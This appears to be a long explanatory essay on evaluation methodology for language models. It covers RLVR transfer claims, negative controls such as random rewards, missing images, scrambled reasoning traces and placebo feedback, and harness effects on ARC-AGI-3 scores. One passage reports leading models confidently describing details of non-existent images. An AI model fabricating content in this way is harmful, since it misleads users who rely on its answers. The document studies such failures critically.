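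If the suggestion about rare subjects is right, RLVR may mostly help models use abilities they already have, and there is less to bring out in an unfamiliar subject. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides further evidence for this. Its researchers trained small models on ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a second model that rated the quality of the responses. This improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics problems did. A gain in coding after mathematics training is therefore weak evidence that mathematical reasoning has carried over, since training with no special connection to mathematics has much the same effect. (Transfer in the other direction was poorer. Open-ended tasks improved most when the training requests were open-ended too.)

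### A gain that starts from chance

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) report an apparently clear case of transfer. They generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered each question without seeing the document. A second model read the document and scored the answer on each criterion, and the total was used as the reward. On new questions of this kind, Llama's average score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%.

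The researchers then tested Llama on benchmarks unrelated to the documents. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who have or are working towards a doctorate in the subject get 65% right, and skilled people from other fields get 34% even with access to the web. Llama's score rose from 25.2% to 33.9% (113 to 152 correct answers). On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, it rose from 24.2% to 32.3% (48 to 64 correct answers).

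The 8.7-point gain on the full set is probably not due to chance. Its standard error is about 3 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the gain is nearly three standard errors. The gain on Diamond is less than two standard errors, and it is not separate evidence because the Diamond questions are part of the full set.

The starting score is the weak point. Every GPQA question has four options, so a model that knows nothing will get about 25% by guessing. Either Llama really knew almost nothing that helped with these questions, or the test failed to register what it knew. Meta's own results for the same model, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), suggest the second:

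| Benchmark | Bhattarai and colleagues, before training | Bhattarai and colleagues, after training | Meta, without the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% | 51.9% |
| GPQA | 25.2% | 33.9% | 32.8% |

The two starting scores agree closely on GSM8K and fairly closely on MATH, but differ by 7.6 points on GPQA. The score after training is only about 1 point, or five questions, above Meta's figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Diamond, Epoch AI lists 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, close to Bhattarai's starting score, while Accenture's catalogue page *llama 3.1 8b instruct* gives 31.8% with step-by-step prompting. The starting score evidently depends a good deal on how evaluators run the test.

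A model could score no better than chance for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Meta's notes on its tests, *eval details*, describe one setup in which the model reasons step by step in up to 2,048 tokens and another in which it answers directly in at most 96. A model that needs to reason will do worse in the second. The scoring program may also fail to find the answer. If Llama chose correctly 32.8% of the time but 23% of its responses had no answer in the expected form, its score would be 0.77 × 32.8%, or about 25%. This is a known problem with GPQA. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models often lose the required answer format after reasoning at length, so a reminder was added to the end of the prompt.

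Bhattarai and colleagues used the same prompt, settings and scoring program before and after training, which makes the comparison consistent. But training that rewards complete and careful answers could also teach a model to state its final choice clearly, which could raise its score without improving its reasoning. They acknowledge that they have only one training run and no confidence intervals.

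Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similar problems in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including one on training with random rewards. In most of them, the score reported for the model before training was well below what other evaluators had measured. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly tested. They recommend giving the original model the correct format for answers, a few worked examples, the recommended settings and the same output limit before attributing any gain to training.

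The simplest check on the GPQA result would be to count the responses with no readable answer before and after training. If that number fell sharply while accuracy on the readable answers stayed the same, the model had mainly learned to present its answers. A second check would use benchmarks where format was never a problem. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 65% on one mathematics benchmark, but bases its claim about reasoning on GSM8K, where the model already formatted its answers correctly and improved from 83% to 88%. By this standard, Bhattarai's evidence about reasoning is the gain of 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH.

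Evaluators could also remove the answer options from many GPQA questions. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a test that presents the same calculation problems both as multiple choice and without options, so that the model must compute the answer. If the rubric training improved scientific reasoning, some of the gain should remain without the options, but none would remain if the model had only become better at naming a letter.

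### Why frontier models seem to do better

The success of frontier models on new planning tasks is compatible with these failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 such tasks for Corrêa and colleagues, but it had probably met the domains in training. Six of the eight domains were also among the ten that Belcamino's small model had practised, and on those six the model produced valid plans for 84% to 100% of its own test problems, which were probably much easier. The frontier results are therefore more comparable to Belcamino's 82.9% on practised domains than to the 0% on unpractised ones.

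Rovers is an exception, because Corrêa's team used it and Belcamino's team held out what appears to be the same domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 Rovers tasks, while the small model solved none of 250. This difference in performance is real, but it doesn't measure transfer to unseen rules.

Frontier models also have advantages that could produce real transfer. They are much larger, have trained on far more kinds of problem than ten planning domains or 193 puzzle generators, and can work through a problem before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro had room to try a course of action and backtrack if it failed. Belcamino's model learned to write the plan directly, in at most 2,048 tokens, a small fraction of Gemini's limit. A planner that cannot search has to find a good next action at every step, which is much harder in a domain it has never practised, so one would expect such a model to loop and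 wander.

None of these studies shows which advantage matters most. To find out, researchers could train otherwise identical models on 10, 50 and 200 domains and test them all on the same unseen ones, with and without room to reason. To test a frontier model, they would need domains invented after its training ended, with rules that differ from those of familiar domains in more than their names. Gemini succeeded with disguised names, so it could plausibly solve some of these problems, but Belcamino's anonymised variant also handled disguised names and then failed completely on new rules.

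## Negative controls: removing what reasoning would need

To build a negative control, an evaluator removes something the claimed ability needs, keeps everything else the same and runs the test again. If the ability produced the original score, the new score should fall to the level of guessing. With Clever Hans, for example, an experimenter could show a number card to the questioner but not to the horse. Hans would still tap the right number if he had been watching the questioner rather than reading the card.

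The same design works for planning. To test whether a model works out its plans from the rules in the prompt, an evaluator can delete the domain file, which contains those rules, and leave the rest. A model that still produces valid Blocksworld plans must have known the rules already, so its plans are not evidence that it can plan from a description.

### Hiding the question or the image

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It labelled about 67% of them correctly on SNLI, a widely used dataset, where guessing would give about 33%. The people who wrote the hypotheses had often used words such as "nobody" when asked for a contradiction, so the classifier could label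 "Nobody is outside" a contradiction without seeing the premise.

Evaluators now run similar controls on multiple-choice tests. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) introduces a Polish benchmark of questions about images. It includes a condition without the question because earlier work had found that models can do well from the answer options alone. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives models each item in four ways: with the image and question, with only the image, with only the question, and with neither. The options stay in all four, so the last condition measures how well models do from the options alone.

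A fixed rule can sometimes score well on a benchmark without any model. For *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026), the researchers needed tests in which a system picks the correct answer from several candidates. Always picking the shortest candidate scored 88.8% on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval, so they dropped both. On the factual tests they kept, the rule scored between 1.4% and 23.2%, which is below chance. But a score far below chance is also a sign that length is a cue, because if the shortest of four candidates is almost never correct, a guesser who rules it out will be right about a third of the time instead of a quarter.

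In many benchmarks for models that read both text and images, models can answer a large share of the questions without the image. In *MMGist* (2026), models that saw only the text answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has university-level questions. According to the paper, the wording can make only one answer plausible, or the question may ask for a fact the model already knows. On the 960 items in *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49% to 60% without the image and 57% to 94% with it.

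Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks and found that the models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. One of the six, MMMU-Pro, is a version of MMMU whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. Three of the models still answered 45% to 50% of its questions correctly without images.

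These percentages include lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for them with this formula:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. The questions had four options, so random guessing would average 25%. Subtracting this from both scores lowers the share kept to 45% (22.9 / 51.0). The correction can also reveal differences between benchmarks with similar uncorrected results. Without images, a small model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on part of MathVerse, but after the correction the figures were 27% and 66%.

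Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the additional accuracy that images provided. This is less damning than it sounds. A model that scored 50% on yes-or-no questions by guessing without images, and 90% with them, would show the same pattern, because the images added 40 points.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 tasks about photographs and other images, passed this control. A model without the images passed only four tasks on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, mostly questions with two possible answers. Random guessing would explain this, since a model guessing on 77 such questions would get about 67 right at least once in three attempts and about 10 right every time. The wording of a few tasks did give away the answer. One asked what had recently created the muddy channel that rescue workers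 were clearing, and the model answered that it was a flash flood.

### Replacing the reward with noise

A negative control for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes the reward independent of whether the answer is right. The model should then have nothing to learn from the reward.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. They trained it with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it had started at 49.4%:

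| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a reward at random, half the time) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the reward being correct. The version of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the figures for random and correct rewards. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, mostly improved little or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect was much smaller on the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, whose questions were newer than the model's training data. Rewards other than the correct one changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and one question is worth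 3.3 points.

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might be strengthening. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the rewards, the model wrote code in around 90% or more of its answers. Prompting it to write code also raised its score.

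The increased use of code probably accounts for only part of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers instead of 65% would have added about 8 points, and using it in every answer would have added 11.5. The model must therefore also have become more accurate with code, without it, or both.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm, GRPO. Clipping keeps training stable by no longer rewarding changes that move a token's probability too far from its previous value. If the limit is 20% of the previous value, a token with a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%. Random rewards push its probability up and down equally, and clipping restricts both directions about equally. A token at 85% has a lower limit of 68%, but its upper limit would be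 102%, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restricts only the decreases, and tokens the model was already very likely to write become even more likely.

### Contamination and other explanations

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was mainly recalling test items from MATH-500. When they gave it only the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none word for word.

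A model could be good at completing text it has not seen before, so this test needs its own control. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated it on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Given the first 80% of each question, the Qwen model completed 12.5% of them exactly and a Llama model 19.9%, compared with 65.8% and 17.8% on MATH-500. General skill at completing text does not explain Qwen's much higher rate on MATH-500.

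Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Their RandomCalculation set contains expressions of 1 to 20 steps that combine whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the Qwen model on 5-step and 10-step problems. Accurate rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

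This is good evidence that the MATH-500 result depended on something about MATH-500, but it doesn't isolate contamination as the cause. Long decimal calculations are also a different kind of problem, and writing code without running it may not help with them. The accurate reward was also more informative than usual because it gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

The same study traced some of the gain to a simpler cause, the chat template, which is the standard text placed around each question. The template substantially lowered the untrained model's score, and training largely restored the score the model could already reach without it. Chandak and colleagues found the same problem in other papers on reinforcement learning.

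Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main explanations. They calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal. They also found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, which can't be explained by Qwen-Math's contamination or its coding habit. They suggest that a stronger model benefits because it writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

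The best evidence against contamination as a complete explanation came in autumn 2026. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training and trained them on freshly generated word problems. For the version saved at the end of the first stage, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. For a version saved shortly after the developers switched to a more selective mix of data, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, but the runs varied widely, and four of the eight reached 59% or more from a start of 13.5%. The effect also varied across the 12 versions from the second stage, where the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above 10 in only three.

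Mao and colleagues also tested the idea that stronger models gain because they write fewer wrong answers. They trained the two versions on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so both had the same mistakes to learn from. The later version still gained more.

| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens existing habits | Why Qwen2.5-Math wrote more code, and why models without a useful habit gained little | The half of the gain that more code does not account for; the calculation by Chen, Li and colleagues that clipping is too weak |
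| Contamination | Why the gains were large on MATH-500 and small on newer problems | Gains on freshly generated problems |
| Recovery from an unsuitable prompt | Why a low starting score rose quickly | Why random rewards lowered the scores of some other models |
| Stronger models write fewer wrong answers | Why gains appeared in several families | Why two models gained differently from the same responses |

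The explanations are compatible, and each may be right for some models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But the evidence for contamination is strong for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds to that evidence by locating the switch to memorised answers in particular layers of the network.

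Correct rewards raised MATH-500 scores by 7.7 points more than random rewards did, and only that extra gain clearly depended on information about which answers were right.

### Scrambling the reasoning

Developers often train models on chain-of-thought examples. If the written steps help because they are sound reasoning about the problem, training on irrelevant steps should not help.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped create Mystery Blocksworld, tested this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the search algorithm A* had explored it, and the final path. A* works outwards from the start, next exploring whichever cell is estimated to give the shortest total route, and the record lists every cell it considered.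 A program can therefore check each step of a model's reasoning, which is rarely possible when the reasoning is written in ordinary language.

For the control, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so that each maze was paired with a genuine A* search of a different maze. Models trained on the swapped records found paths about as well as models trained on the right ones, and did better on mazes of unfamiliar types. Both did much better than models trained on paths alone. Models trained on the right records often reached a correct path through invalid steps, and reinforcement learning improved their paths without making the steps more valid.

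In this setting, the benefit of the records did not depend on their being about the maze. Swapping them left other features unchanged, such as their length and format and the practice of writing at length before answering, and one of these may explain the benefit. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, lists similar results from other tasks. In one, models trained on incorrect intermediate steps for factual questions did better than models trained on correct ones.

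The findings from the maze models may not hold for large models. The maze models were trained only on mazes, and a model trained on most of the web may use written steps quite differently. The control also tests what is useful in training, and a model could learn from scrambled examples but still depend on its own steps when it answers. To test that, evaluators have to change the steps while the model is working. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning. The model's answer usually changed on some tasks but mostly stayed the same on others.

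### Placebo feedback

Programmers often ask a model to repair code it wrote by showing it the code and the failed tests. If the second attempt succeeds, the feedback may have helped, or the model may only have needed another try. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated these possibilities with a design like that of a drug trial.

He used three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The sample was 290 pairs of a model and a programming task that the model had failed in all eight earlier attempts. In each condition, the model had four more attempts at every task. The placebo was a list of general programming requirements, with as many bullet points as the real list of failed tests.

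| What the model saw besides the task | Tasks solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed code and the failed tests | 26 |
| The failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed code and placebo bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed code only | 8 |

The content of the feedback did matter. With the real test results, the model solved 22 tasks that it did not solve with the placebo, and with the placebo it solved 7 that it did not solve with the real results. If the content made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur about 0.4% of the time. A study that compared the second row with the last would have found that test results more than tripled the number of solved tasks.

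But the models did just as well when they started over. Showing a model its failed code seems to have made it perform worse, and the test results only offset that loss. Without the first row, the experiment would have appeared to show that self-repair works.

İşcan is cautious about how far this result generalises. The advantage over the placebo reversed in a separate sample of 60 tasks, and in later experiments the two strongest kinds of feedback did no better than their placebos. Larger models, or models trained to use feedback, may benefit more, and the same design would work equally well for testing them.

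### Agents that do nothing

Negative controls for agents remove the reasoned choice of actions. A do-nothing agent takes no action, and a random agent picks among the available actions by chance. If either scores well, a high score on the benchmark doesn't require good decisions.

τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests, such as changing a flight, by talking to a simulated customer and editing a database. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent that did nothing succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks. Some requests break the airline's rules, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that never touches the database produces that outcome every time. Subtracting 38 points from every score would not solve this, since an agent that reads the rules and refuses deserves credit. It is better to report the tasks that require a change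 separately from those that do not, because a do-nothing agent fails all of the first kind.

A random agent's success rate depends on how many actions it can take. In the smallest Blocksworld problem, blocks A and B are on the table and the goal is to put A on B. An agent that picks legal actions at random has a 25% chance of succeeding with its first two actions. If it gets 20 actions and the test stops as soon as it reaches the goal, its chance is 82%. Evaluators should therefore give the random agent the same number of actions as the system they are testing.

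### How controls mislead

Removing an input can change how a model approaches the task. When evaluators withhold an image, they often tell the model so and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out and saying nothing. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told the image was missing, so the usual control can make a benchmark look sounder than it is. Without the warning, models often answered as if they had an image. On 200 questions about non-existent images, leading models confidently described image details more than 60% of the time on average.

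A control can also remove too many questions. Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this deleted about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. But if three models guess independently on four-option questions, at least one will be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), so the rule deletes many questions that do need the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) applied such a rule with five models. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% expected from guessing alone, and 17.5% of the open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works.

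Scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, below the 20% expected from guessing. A score below chance is possible because the cleaning keeps only questions the model got wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero.

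The opposite mistake is to leave a cue behind. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens, so neither contained any mathematics. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. The only meaningful text left in the prompts was an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer in a certain format. When the researchers replaced that with random tokens too, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Without this second test, they might have concluded that the model could improve without any information about the task.

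When a model succeeds without something that reasoning would need, this proves that the answers can be reached another way, but not that a particular model reached them that way. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every leading model that was given the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions clearly contain strong cues, but the radiologists presumably still used the X-rays, and some of the models may have too.

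To find out whether a model uses the image or answers without it, evaluators need a test on which the two approaches lead to different answers. They could replace an X-ray with one that makes another option correct and see whether the model changes its answer. A less direct method is to look only at items the model gets wrong without the image. *HumanVQA* did this by repeating its analysis on those items, which numbered 317 to 498 depending on the model.

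### Minimum checks for claims about RLVR

Tu and colleagues propose a short list of checks that researchers should make before they attribute a gain to better reasoning:

- **Equal budgets.** The models before and after training get the same number of attempts and the same settings. Researchers plot accuracy against the number of attempts and report at least three runs. One model with a published score of 46.7% on AIME 2024 scored 30.9% under standard conditions.
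- **Unanswered questions.** A model can raise its score by attempting questions that it used to decline. On one set of factual questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 unanswered, and a version trained for reasoning left 63. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1%. Researchers should also report whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy and, if another model grades the answers, how much the scores change with the grader's instructions.
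- **Contamination.** Researchers test whether the model can complete the benchmark's questions from their first part, and include at least one benchmark on which it can't.

These checks do not include a run with uninformative rewards. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding one and testing on several model families. One such run is not enough because results vary widely between runs. In the OLMo-2 experiment where random rewards helped most, half of the eight runs ended at 59% or higher. A researcher who had run only one of the others could have concluded that random rewards had little effect.

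## Changing the software around the model: the ARC-AGI-3 results

An evaluator can also keep the model and the problems the same and change only the harness, which is the software around the model. If the score then changes a lot, it depends partly on the harness, but this doesn't establish which score better measures the model. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, where one model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

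### The games and the scoring

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which language models receive as text. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell, and sees the new grid. Nothing moves between turns. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, only elements such as objects, shapes and gravity. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. As a negative control, ARC Prize Foundation ran players that chose moves at random for up to a million steps, and required that they never complete a level beyond the tutorial.

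ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whose rules have little in common with those of the public games. Of the private games, 55 form the semi-private set, and the foundation keeps the other 55 for its competition.

The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people who saw the game for the first time. For each level, the human baseline is the number of actions taken by a middle-ranked player among those who completed it. The level score is:

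level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, its score for the level is (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 40, the score is about 6%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, and caps the extra credit for using fewer actions than the baseline.

Each level is weighted by its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. In a five-level game, a model that completes only the first three levels, in 10, 20 and 40 actions against a baseline of 10 for each, scores (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) / 15, or about 11%.

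Because squaring magnifies changes in efficiency, a model could triple its score by taking 42% fewer actions, without completing any more levels. Weak models also bunch together near zero, so the forum user momom2 objected in *momom2's shortform* that the score is uninformative until a model approaches human performance. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the human testers averaged 48%, so 100% is not an average person's score.

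### Two forms of overfitting

The foundation distinguishes two ways in which a system can be overfitted to ARC-AGI-3:

- **Task-specific overfitting.** Somebody who knows the public games builds or trains a system, then tests it on the same games.
- **Domain-specific overfitting.** Somebody builds a system to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on many lookalike games or by writing strategies for such games into the harness.

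The harness that replays human moves is an extreme case of the task-specific kind. It scores 100% on the public games without any reasoning, so the foundation never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. It lists them separately on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results. By the end of July 2026, three systems there had public scores of 99% or more.

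Private games expose task-specific overfitting, because recorded moves for one game are useless in another. They are much less help in detecting domain-specific overfitting. For example, advice in a harness to try every key once and then look for whatever moved may be as useful in a private game as in a public one.

To keep such advice out, the foundation at first tested every model with the same minimal setup. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The model had no tools. momom2 compared this to banning chain of thought from ARC-AGI-1.

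### Harnesses built on three games

The foundation supported its decision with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested these harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The results varied widely between games. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way.

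The foundation concluded from this that the text format was not limiting the models' performance, and that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

The TR87 result supports the first conclusion, at least for that game, since the model played it well through the same interface, but it does not support the second. The Duke team built the harnesses on three other games, so TR87 and BP35 were both new to the team. Transfer succeeded on TR87, where the score jumped to 97.1%, and failed on BP35.

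A fair test of the second conclusion would compare the average gain on the three development games with that on the other 22. The community leaderboard allows a rough estimate, since it lists an agent by the Duke team, apparently the same one, with 50.2% over all 25 public games. If the agent scored 100% on the three development games, it averaged about 43% on the other 22. That is a large drop, but still far above the 0.5% that Opus 4.6 scored on the semi-private games without a harness. The gains transferred only partially, and the amount varied by game.

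The Duke harness lets the model run Python code to search the record of its own earlier moves. Nothing in this memory aid is specific to the rules of ls20 or vc33, which may explain why the harness transferred at all.

### The dispute over discarded reasoning

Official scores stayed very low for some months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports semi-private scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Anthropic's Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

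On July 29, OpenAI objected that the official test harness had held its model back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded this reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

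A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, that limit allows the conversation to hold at most about 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for level 6 of vc33. If a model played this level as efficiently as a person, the start of the level would drop out of the conversation before the model reached the end.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it already used in its own products. One retained the private reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, replaced old messages with a summary instead of deleting them. Together they had a large effect:

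| GPT-5.6 Sol | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |

The score nearly tripled, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. It got further in the games as well as progressing faster. In one game, it completed all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

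The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the first is for public games and the second for semi-private ones. If the settings had raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have been about 22%, still below Opus 5. The ARC Prize Foundation's April paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while its current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

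François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, responded by ruling out harnesses that are made for it or contain knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepted general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its customers. He said that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

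Chollet's rule depends on where the software came from, which outsiders can usually check. It prevents developers from building their knowledge of the games into the harness, but they could still use that knowledge to train the model.

### Two harnesses, reported separately

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses and announced that it would label future scores by harness. The standard harness is the same for all companies. It keeps the model's visible replies, in which the model can leave notes for itself, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own tools for managing long conversations, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

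ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the semi-private scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

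The foundation ran each test once, and a model's result on a single game can vary a lot between runs. But an average over 55 games varies much less, so chance can't explain differences of 36 points or more in every row.

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% with the effort set to none, 34 points above its best score on the standard harness. With no private reasoning, the adapter should have had little to retain, so most of the rise from 35.2% on the standard harness at the same setting presumably came from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. One possible reason is that a model that cannot reason privately works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

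OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gave only the 99.9%. Many news reports then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the official harness of July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mistake and admits that TNW made it too. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain and is not explained by the software around the models.

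TNW's headline, by contrast, overstates the adapter's role. The adapter contains no information about the games, and it doesn't produce near-perfect scores with every model. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 9 of the 25 public games with Google's own adapter. Astra needed a suitable harness to score 99.9%, but a much weaker model could not have reached that score with the same harness.

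By November, several models scored close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

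Which of the two models scores higher therefore depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 was about 9 points ahead on the standard one, where a model has to decide for itself what to write down. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2 points ahead in the results table, which gives one score per model. The table does not name the harness, so its other comparisons are uncertain too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but scored 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may be due to the harness.

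### Which part of the adapter helped

OpenAI changed both settings at once, so its results do not show how much each contributed. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, took the two official harnesses apart. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games with four configurations:

| Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning retained | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Average |
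|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted (standard) | Yes | No | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
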